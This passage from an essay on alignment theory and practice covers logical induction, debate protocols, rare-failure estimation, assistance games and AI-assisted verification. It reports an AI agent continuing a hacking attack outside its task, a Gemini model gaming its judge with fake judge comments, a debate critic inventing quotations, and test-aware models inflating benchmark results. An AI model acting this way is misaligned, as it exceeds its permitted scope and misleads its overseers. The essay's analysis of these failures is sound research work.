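Theorists have had more success with the narrower question of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. An agent that can't simulate its successor needs something like this, because it has to judge the result of a computation without running it.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the axioms of arithmetic, and a perfect Bayesian reasoner must already be certain of it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced this demand with a weaker one based on a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the share's price.

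Suppose the market charges 20 cents for a share that pays $1 if the *n*th digit of π is a 7. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who keeps selling these shares makes an average of 10 cents on each. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader with limited losses can make unlimited profits using a strategy that takes polynomial time to compute. The price must therefore approach 10 cents, as long as no efficient strategy predicts the digits better than chance.

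The algorithm that meets this criterion works as follows:

1. Combine the efficient trading strategies, each with a limited budget, into one large trader that would make unlimited profits if any of them could.
2. On day *n*, work out what this trader would buy and sell at any given prices.
3. Search for prices at which the trader can gain at most 2^−*n* dollars, whichever statements turn out to be true.
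4. Use those prices as the day's probabilities.

The large trader's total gain can never exceed

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1$$

dollar, so no efficient strategy can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that many other good properties follow from the same criterion. For example, the reasoner learns to trust its own future beliefs more than its current ones.

Unlike AIXI, this algorithm would run on a large enough computer, but step 3 is a brute-force search. If the trader bets on 20 statements and prices are in whole cents, there are 101^20 possible price lists, or about 10^40, and the program may have to check each one against a million combinations of true and false. Whole cents would also soon be too coarse. No one can compute in advance how long the prices will take to settle, because a program that could do so could also separate the provable statements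 from the disprovable ones, which logicians have shown to be impossible. The algorithm, specified in 2016, is an in-principle solution to one part of the alignment problem, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical".

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Steam engines pumped water out of mines for about a century before Sadi Carnot began the theory of thermodynamics in 1824. Alignment methods in use today have a similar history. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a second network learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. If answers A and B score *r*_A and *r*_B, the usual formula for the probability that people prefer A is

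$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\,r_B-r_A}},$$

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score well. In a variant called Constitutional AI, a model generates much of the feedback itself by applying a list of written principles.

Neither method began as a more practical version of an ideal that was known to work. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, notes that they don't guarantee that a misaligned system will fail. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, describes them as practical engineering and cites experiments in which stronger training on an imperfect score at first improved a model's real performance and then made it worse. Großmann also quotes an AI agent from a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. The agent noted that the attack was outside its intended task, but reasoned,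 "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

The theorists had not expected practitioners to wait for their theory. In Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a participant predicted that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning". The worry was that a system built this way would lack the guarantees engineers want in safety-critical systems.

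In the comments on MIRI's 2015 post, a critic named jacob_cannell compared machine learning to computer graphics, where nobody looks for the exact answer and programmers judge each approximation by trying it. jacob_cannell added that assuming unlimited computing power might even point researchers in the wrong direction. A game can simulate an endless world by computing only what the player sees, but someone who starts with infinite power has no reason to think of that. Another commenter suspected that the diamond puzzle arises only for an agent like AIXI, which looks for a single true model of the world. A limited agent would switch between rough and detailed models and mainly need to keep them consistent.

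Nate Soares, who wrote the post, replied that the builders of expert systems, the hand-written rule collections of the 1970s, could have made the same argument. He thought they would have been wrong, because Judea Pearl and others later found a proper theory of uncertain reasoning. jacob_cannell countered that this theory had displaced expert systems in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that neural networks were displacing them in most others. Soares also wondered how a programmer from the future would explain the way an AI models the world, and whether the answer might be "it's just a big neural net that I trained for a long time". Eleven years later, programmers say roughly that. The critics were right about how people would build capable AI, but that doesn't settle whether the same approach can make it safe.

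### Have researchers proved that alignment is impossible?

Several recent papers say that no ideal solution exists. Many of them build on a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. A program could run any proposed alignment checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, identifies Rice's theorem as the core of an earlier argument of this kind.

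*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives a more natural example. A program looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe only if it finds one. It never opens the safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved. Watching the program run can reveal a violation but can never rule one out. Pérez-Acle proved that any correct rulebook of *n* bits must fail to approve some safe program about *n* bits long. However, simulations with 2.2 million random programs suggested that such cases are deliberately constructed rather than typical.

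Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept Rice's theorem but point out that it covers arbitrary programs. Engineers can choose which programs to build and assemble them from parts they have already proved safe. An ordinary neural network always finishes after a fixed number of steps. If its input has *L* bits and there is a rule for judging each output, a checker can try all 2^*L* inputs. For 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, this would take longer than the stars will last, but it is an in-principle solution in the same sense as Shannon's chess search.

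Melo and colleagues also propose a method that needs less computation. The system checks each output before releasing it and substitutes a harmless answer if the output fails. This keeps the guarantee without a search, but it requires a rule for checking outputs, and they acknowledge that writing this rule is the main difficulty.

Other results concern how much work checking alignment takes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) finds that checking a fixed finite system is possible in principle but intractable in the worst case. Agarwal proves that no checker can pass every aligned system, reject every misaligned one and always finish in polynomial time, although any two of these are achievable. Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with a toy system that outputs 1 for inputs above some threshold between 0 and 1, and counts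 as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same outputs at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, so a tester who tries only those inputs can't tell them apart. A tester who knows the limit could do so with a single test at 0.05. The example therefore makes testing look harder than it has to be, though the general point stands because real systems have no single number to test.

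Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication it takes for *N* people and AI systems to agree approximately on *M* goals. In the worst case the number of bits is at least proportional to

$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon),$$

where ε is the disagreement they will tolerate. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable. With a constant of 1, though, ten participants could agree on 1,000 goals to within 1% by exchanging about 660,000 bits, less than a typical photograph. The bound becomes prohibitive when the number of goals is comparable to the number of possible situations, so it is really an argument for choosing a short list of goals.

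In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) conclude from undecidability that perfect alignment is unattainable, and propose letting AI agents with different aims keep each other in check. They tested this with ten ethical debates between language models, in which openly available models changed their opinions more than proprietary ones. This supports the proposal only weakly, because the experiment measured changes of opinion and not whether the mixture of agents prevented harm.

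These results rule out a universal checker, but they don't rule out building one aligned system. Similarly, SAT's worst-case hardness hasn't stopped engineers from solving industrial formulas. The comparison is less reassuring if a capable AI wrote the program to pass the check. Circuit designers don't try to defeat SAT solvers, but such an AI might look for the rare cases that the checker misses.

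### No agreed score

Chess programmers could count wins, and protein researchers could compare predictions with measured structures, but alignment has no agreed measurement. Großmann argues that human values differ between people, conflict with each other and change over time, partly because of AI. A fair procedure for choosing the goals would help, but people would have to agree on what makes a procedure fair. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified goals may be achievable, and objects mainly to treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once and for all.

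Even an agreed test can mislead if an AI system recognises that it is being tested, whereas a protein folds the same way whether or not anyone measures it. Großmann cites a study in which models trained on texts about how models are evaluated refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that familiarity with testing can inflate the results.

Of the earlier cases, encryption and proofs of correct computation are the closest to alignment because, as in alignment, the guarantee is the whole purpose and a weakened system can look fine in normal use. Theory came first in both, but cryptographers could state exactly what an attacker must not be able to do. Alignment theorists can do the same only for parts of their problem, such as reasoning about unproved statements or checking outputs against a given rule, and idealized solutions have already come first for those parts.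 Practice is ahead of theory in deciding what goals an AI should have, and it isn't clear that an exact ideal for this will ever exist.

### How many failures are affordable?

Researchers in the earlier fields could also fail repeatedly without doing much harm. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and returned the next year with specific mistakes fixed, and the first protein prediction contest went badly without hurting anyone. MIRI argues that trial and error won't be enough for an AI much more capable than people, because a powerful search can succeed in ways its designers never thought to test. In a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, an evolutionary program was supposed to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. One of its designs instead used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation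 that left out radio waves would not have revealed this.

jacob_cannell's answer was to test early, on systems that are still weak, and to keep the designs that behave well as they grow more capable. Developers have in fact been able to learn from many failures of this kind, including the 2026 hacking incident. Early testing works if a stronger system fails in the same ways as a weaker one, only more often or more visibly. It could fail badly if a system starts to hide its faults once it is capable enough to do so, and in that case a theory developed beforehand would be worth a great deal more.

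## How far have idealized alignment proposals moved toward use?

Three of the exact methods that theorists have specified for parts of the alignment problem have moved some way toward use. Debate between AI systems has gone furthest, and in 2026 it improved the training of a language model on maths problems. A method for calculating how often a neural network will fail works only on untrained networks. Assistance games, in which an AI system has to work out what its user wants, have been applied to a building task in the video game Minecraft.

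### Debate between unlimited debaters

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed supervising AI systems by having two of them debate. One system answers a question, the other attacks the answer, and a person judges who won. Developers train both systems to win. They hoped the debaters would narrow a dispute too complex for the judge to one simple enough to decide.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other objects that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first defends the function by tracing through it. The second disputes a step that relies on a software library, and the dispute comes down to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of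 the code.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge working in polynomial time can settle any question that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computer took. This covers every problem in NP and probably many harder ones. But finding the winning reply may take the honest debater exponentially many steps, so the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

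### Arguments with a hidden flaw

In 2020 Beth Barnes and colleagues tried debate with human debaters and judges. They reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose a debater defends a false answer with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can only pick a step at random, and 999 times out of 1,000 the judge will find that step sound. The judge can't reject all such arguments, because a correct argument of 1,000 steps looks the same. A debater with unlimited computing power would find the wrong step, but a real debater would usually lose.

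### Writing the argument out in full

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed the honest debater's need for unlimited computing power. It needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent with no computational limits. One debater writes out all its reasoning, the other points to a step it disputes, and the judge checks that step. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning, so a person checking a legal contract would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand.

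One theory of AI debate treats human judgement as a black box that can be consulted during a debate but that no formula describes. The main theorems about interactive proofs with a single prover fail in that setting, so the method needs two competing debaters.

The drawback is that a debater has to write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. In the programming example, it would have to document how and why every part of the code works, whereas the 2018 version required this only for the part in dispute. The theorem doesn't cover a model that reaches a good answer but can't spell out its reasons.

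A result from February 2026 measures how little the judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a question that a circuit of *m* logic gates can answer. One debater writes down the output of every gate. The other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂ *m* bits, and then the gate's output and its two inputs, which take three more. The total is at most

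$$\log_2 m + 3.$$

For a circuit of 2^30 gates, about a billion, the judge reads 33 bits. This number can't be reduced much, because a judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits for any question whose answer depends on all *n* bits of the input.

The result suits calculations better than it suits most questions people would want to debate, because nobody knows how to write "is this research plan safe?" as a circuit. The paper also again assumes all-powerful debaters, although checking a circuit gate by gate doesn't require much computing power. Finally, it counts bits, but the main constraint on a real debate is the time a person needs to think about what those bits mean.

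### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, which appeared in 2025, brings back the gradual narrowing of the dispute without requiring anyone to find the flaw:

1. The *prover* splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The *estimator* gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
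4. They repeat this with the chosen claim, until they reach one that a person can judge.

In the example with 1,000 steps, the estimator no longer has to know which step is wrong. It can lower its probabilities a little for all of them. The prover doesn't know which step is wrong either, so it can't point to a clearly mistaken probability, and the estimator wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can do this, on average over many questions, without using much more computation than the prover.

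The same tactic would defeat some honest arguments. If an argument needs all of its 1,000 independent steps to be right, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of holding. The theorem guarantees that an honest prover will win only if it can find a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities. Unstable arguments lose even when they are correct, which makes the method less useful but not less safe, because false arguments still lose.

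The first version of the main theorem was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (how likely one claim is given what is known about others), but the proof works only with the probability of each claim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and they coauthored the corrected version, dated July 2026. Experiments were unlikely to reveal the mistake, since no trained debater plays exactly as the theorem assumes.

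In October 2026 the three of them and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain it with a majority vote in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover says 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the prover must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper that doesn't support the claim.

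If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single mistake would overturn the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The new rules let the opponent object that such an argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses.

Each smaller claim can lead to another round of the same kind. If the opponent has at least a one in *ρ* chance of choosing well in each of *d* rounds, it exposes a false claim in at least one of every *ρ^d* debates on average. With *ρ* = 4 and five rounds, that is one in 1,024. Checking every claim in a tree with 99 branches at each level would mean checking 99^5, or about 9.5 billion. A thousand debates about one question would still take a lot of work, but honesty is now each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does.

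Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box. To improve substantially on debate, theorists will have to make assumptions about how people judge.

### What happened with real models

Experiments have mostly tested much simpler debates than the theorems describe. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary setup, the model wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate setup, the model also acted as a critic, and the judge read its critique before deciding. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

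Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. It added comments that seemed to come from the judge, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap, or only about two percentage points. The stability matters more than this gain because, on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when to stop training.

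The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it won almost every debate by writing very long critiques, so the team penalised critiques above a limit of 50 to 150 words. When the team weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first debater reply made the weakened judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues think that, without restrictions like the word limit, models trained to debate will normally learn to exploit the judge. The theorems don't rule this out, because they assume that the judge evaluates simple claims correctly.

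An experiment that used less compute also supported longer debates. In *debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Gould, Martin and colleagues selected the most successful of several attempts instead of training the debaters, and found that deeper debates were harder to exploit.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming and logic puzzles. Debate beat one-sided advice for only three of the pairs. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Replies after the first critique made no measurable difference, unlike in DeepMind's experiments with weakened judges. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check that both conditions hold before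 relying on debate.

The best recent evidence on human judges comes from 507 judgements about unfamiliar science and technology in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People chose between two statements before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, though guessing would have scored 50%. After advice from a single AI system, accuracy was about 50%. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

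The first attempt to train models on prover-estimator debate failed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) found that the debaters either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing useful. They conclude that training can fail to find an honest strategy even when that strategy is the best one in theory. However, the experiment is weak evidence about larger models, because their model had only about a billion parameters and sometimes failed to output a valid probability before training.

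The nearest thing to practical use is in mathematics. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the critique. This resembles debate, but it wasn't designed to meet the conditions of the theorems.

### Calculating how often a network fails

A judge can only correct failures that come up, and a model that fails once in a billion uses may never fail during training. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, wants to calculate the probability of such rare failures from a network's weights.

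ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains why this could work. Suppose a program flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. If researchers know the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10^−18. Measuring the three probabilities separately takes roughly three million runs, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10^18.

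Few networks come apart so neatly. In 2022 Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu looked for a general way to make such estimates, by assuming that quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection between them. ARC's *matching sampling principle* of 2025 sets a standard for these methods. It says that every network has an explanation of its structure, not much longer than the list of its weights, that would let a program estimate the network's average output at least as well as random sampling does in the same time. If *M* is the output and *G* the estimate, a program that runs for as long as 1/ε² random trials must achieve

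$$\big(G - \mathbb{E}[M]\big)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}[M].$$

With 10,000 trials, for example, ε is 0.01. The right-hand side is the average squared error of sampling, so the program has to match it without relying on samples.

The principle has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network. Developers would also need a way to find the explanation. ARC hopes a second program could build it up during training, using about as much computation as the training itself.

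The principle is a conjecture. It requires the estimate to be *mechanistic*, meaning deduced from the network's structure, but ARC has no formal definition of that word. So there is not yet an algorithm for trained networks, even one that assumes unlimited computing power. ARC does have an exact algorithm for networks with random weights, which every network has before training.

### Estimating without running the network

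Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, describe the algorithm. An MLP is a plain network in which every neuron receives signals from all the neurons in the layer before. The basic technique, *cumulant propagation*, comes from the 2022 paper. Instead of passing individual inputs through the network, the program passes a description of all possible inputs:

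1. Start with the distribution of the inputs, here independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Calculate how the weights of the next layer change the distribution.
3. Calculate how the activation function changes it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each layer, then read off the average output.

For a neuron with two inputs and weights 0.6 and 0.8, the weighted sum is again a bell curve with mean 0, and its variance is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A rectified linear unit then replaces negative values with zero, which makes the average output exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.06.

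After the first layer, the signals no longer follow exact bell curves, so the program tracks *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are averages, the second-order ones are variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. These departures are small in a wide random network because each neuron adds up many small and almost unrelated signals. For a network *n* neurons wide, tracking cumulants up to order *K* gives an average squared error proportional to 1/*n*^*K*.

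If the target error ε is small enough, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε² on a network of width *n*, while sampling takes *n*²/ε². It should therefore be faster than sampling on any sufficiently wide network of a given depth. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, it beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked cumulants up to order 4 did worse than sampling.

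The results for rare events matter more for safety. Sampling with 5,695 random runs gives almost no information about events much rarer than one in 5,695. With a similar amount of computation, Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of events a hundred times rarer, about one in 570,000, with a typical error of under 30%. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the program often takes longer than sampling in practice because nobody has seriously optimised it.

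### From random networks to trained ones

The algorithm works because random weights have no pattern, but training gives them one. High-order departures from the bell curve, which are negligible in a random network, can then determine what the network does. There are far too many to track, so the program would need advice about which ones matter.

ARC compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be a way to update the advice after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress, but not a solution, for networks with two layers of weights where only the second was trained.

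Wu and colleagues used their estimates in place of samples to train one small network, with layers eight neurons wide, to imitate a random network twice as wide. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights. A real application would also have to handle inputs such as text, which no simple formula describes, and would need a trustworthy program for recognising catastrophes.

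In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, now ARC's executive director, describes the project as two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that everything a network does has an explanation. The second, to which he gives less than a 50% chance, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete. If the project fails, he sees a significant probability that this will be clear within 6 to 12 months. These are guesses, and they presumably lean towards optimism because he runs the project.

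### Assistance games

Debate and ARC's estimates are ways of catching bad behaviour. An *assistance game* instead changes what the AI system is trying to achieve. Alan Fern and colleagues described the idea in 2014, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave it the form that alignment researchers use in 2016. A person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one reward, but only the person knows what earns it. Together they try to maximise

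$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

At step *t*, *s* is the situation, *a^H* is the person's action, and *a^R* is the assistant's action. *R* is the reward, γ is a number that can make later rewards count for less, and θ is the goal that the assistant can't see.

The assistant has to infer θ from what the person does. A chatbot trained on people's ratings can score higher by misleading them, because its score depends only on their approval. In an assistance game, the score depends on the person's actual goal, so deceiving them about the result does not raise the score. An assistant that is unsure of the goal also has a reason to ask.

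An exact solution would keep a probability for every possible goal, update them all by Bayes' rule after each action, and plan through every possible future. This would take far too much computation for any realistic task. Early experiments used small grids with about ten or fewer possible goals. The method also needs an accurate model of how people act, or the assistant may misread their goals.

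### A building assistant in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger problem. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are 1,100 positions in the building area, ten types of block and more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct change to a block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

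AssistanceZero uses a neural network to estimate the probability of each type of block at each position. This takes 11,000 numbers and avoids listing the possible houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next. Monte Carlo tree search, adapted from AlphaZero, uses both predictions to choose the assistant's actions during training.

The assistant did better when Laidlaw and colleagues separated guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A standard learning method had to learn both at once from a very noisy reward, and it mostly learned to build nothing, because wrong guesses lost it points. Rewarding it only for its own actions helped slightly, but they warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building. A small shortcut in training can therefore remove the property that makes assistance games attractive.

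The assistant trained with a simulated builder. Simulated builders based on nearly perfect play built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly. The best simulated builder combined tree search with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions.

With AssistanceZero's help, the simulated builder needed 179 actions per house instead of 245, and the assistant built 26% of the house. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as chatbots are in the first stage of their training, built only 3%. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. AssistanceZero could also learn from corrections. When it had built walls too high and the player removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

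Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a way to apply the method to language models. The actions would be chat messages, and the hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The judge would know the task description and be as capable as the assistant, so it should be harder to fool than a user. But the Gemini model in DeepMind's experiment learned to fool an AI judge. In Minecraft, a program can count the correct blocks, but most of what people want from an assistant can't be measured this way.

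### The dates so far

| | Debate | Estimating rare failures | Assistance games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealization removed | Unlimited computing power | Exact average over all inputs | Exact planning for every possible goal |
| What replaced it | Arguments that are written out in full or stable | A limited set of cumulants for each layer | Learned predictions and tree search |
| What remains | Judges that debaters can fool | Trained networks and real inputs | Goals that no program can score |
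| Specification date | 2018 | 2022 | 2016 |
| Prototype date | 2024 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Practical date | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 | None by December 2026 |
| Wait so far | 8 years | 4 years | 10 years |

The prototype dates leave out toy versions, such as the image-guessing game in the 2018 debate paper and the small grids used for assistance games. The debate prototype dates from 2024, when Samuel Arnesen and colleagues trained language models to debate and found that the training made a judge more accurate. The dates for rare failures apply only to random networks. Nobody has specified a method that works on trained networks, so there is no start date to measure from.

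All three waits are shorter than 12 years, the shortest lag among the eight earlier problems. It would have been surprising for any of these methods to be practical by now, so their absence from everyday use is weak evidence against them.

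## Can AI research shorten the lag enough to matter?

If debate or assistance games take as long to become practical as SAT solving did, nobody will be able to rely on them until the late 2050s. AI models might shorten that wait, because they now do some of the kinds of engineering and theoretical work that took up the time in earlier cases.

### Evolving a better SAT solver

SAT solving offers a clear test, because yearly competitions show how fast people improve the programs. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, built SATLUTION, a system in which language models rewrite whole solvers. They gave it five solvers from the 2024 competition and ran 70 cycles of improvement:

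1. One Claude model studies the code and the results so far, and plans a change.
2. A second Claude model edits the code.
3. A checking program compiles the new solver and runs it on 115 easy formulas to catch crashes and obvious errors.
4. A stricter check uses harder formulas with known answers. It tests every solution against its formula, and a separate program checks every proof that a formula is unsatisfiable.
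5. A solver that passes runs on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, spread over hundreds of processors, and the results go back to the first model.

Yu and colleagues then tried the evolved solvers on the 2025 competition's formulas, which SATLUTION had never used. The best three solved 347, 345 and 344 formulas. On the same machines, the competition's winner solved 334 and the runner-up 331.

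A lead of 13 formulas equals about a year of human progress, since the best solvers gained about ten formulas a year on the 2022 competition set between 2016 and 2020. SATLUTION took only weeks. The language models cost $1,938, and the 90,000 hours of processor time would have cost $9,000 to $13,500 at commercial prices.

People still did important parts of the work. When the models ran without help, they often got stuck on wrong answers and memory errors. They also lacked the SAT expertise to choose good research directions, so in later cycles Yu and colleagues chose the strategies and left the programming to the models. Most of the changes were refinements, such as better rules for simplifying learned clauses and a more compact way to store watched literals, and none was a new idea on the scale of clause learning.

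*AutoSAT* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit. The models it tested couldn't write a competitive solver from scratch, mainly because they could handle only a limited amount of text at once. But when they rewrote parts of a small existing solver, the modified solver beat MiniSat, which is widely used in industry, on 12 of 19 sets of formulas, and the much stronger Kissat on four.

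Larger gains are possible on less developed methods. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) had language models redesign a solver that simulates a physical system that comes to rest when it reaches a solution. On formulas with 2,560 variables, the new design needed a median of about 655,000 steps. The original, even after careful tuning, solved fewer than half of the formulas within 25 million steps. The formulas were generated randomly around a hidden solution, and the new design was compared with an older solver of the same unusual kind, so the result doesn't show an advantage over clause learning.

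### From program logic to machine-written proofs

Formal verification, or proving that a program behaves as intended, has had a longer wait. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare worked out the basic rules in the late 1960s. In Hoare's notation,

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

means that if statement *P* is true before program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. For example, if *x* is at least 0 before a program adds 1 to it, *x* is at least 1 afterwards.

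Loops are harder, because somebody has to find an *invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass. For a program that adds up a list one number at a time, a suitable invariant is "the total equals the sum of the first *i* numbers". It is true at the start, when *i* and the total are both 0, and each pass keeps it true. When *i* reaches the length of the list, the total must be the sum of the whole list. This proof covers every possible list, which testing cannot do.

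Brute-force search for such proofs is too slow to be practical, so people had to write them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) names CompCert, a verified compiler from 2005, as one of the first major successes. The best-known later example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a team finished verifying in 2009. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) says that verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that pace, verifying a million lines would take about 2,300 person-years.

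Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this. Language models make mistakes, but a small, trustworthy program checks each proof and rejects it if any step is wrong, so the model can try again. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early version of the coding agent Claude Code that completed many complex steps alone but still needed a person as its "project manager".

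By October 2026 Claude could work on a much larger scale. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), a joint project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers had already written *fuzz tests*, which run code on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes, for these libraries. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the team automatically converted these tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that none of the more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs of up to 64 megabytes causes a failure.

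The proofs total about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as seL4's. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

But the guarantee is much weaker than seL4's. The seL4 proof shows that the code does what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude's proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but a library could still give wrong answers. The proofs also depend on the accuracy of a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

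After Hoare's 1969 paper, it took 40 years to get a proof of one small, critical program and 57 to get proofs about ordinary libraries in bulk. AI seems to have shortened the second lag considerably, since no human team was close to writing 180 million lines of proof.

Claude has also sped up the checking of mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which is 13 million lines long. A group of mathematicians had been working on the same task since 2024. Both efforts started from a proof that people already understood, so they had to write out the details rather than discover the argument.

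### A contest in alignment theory

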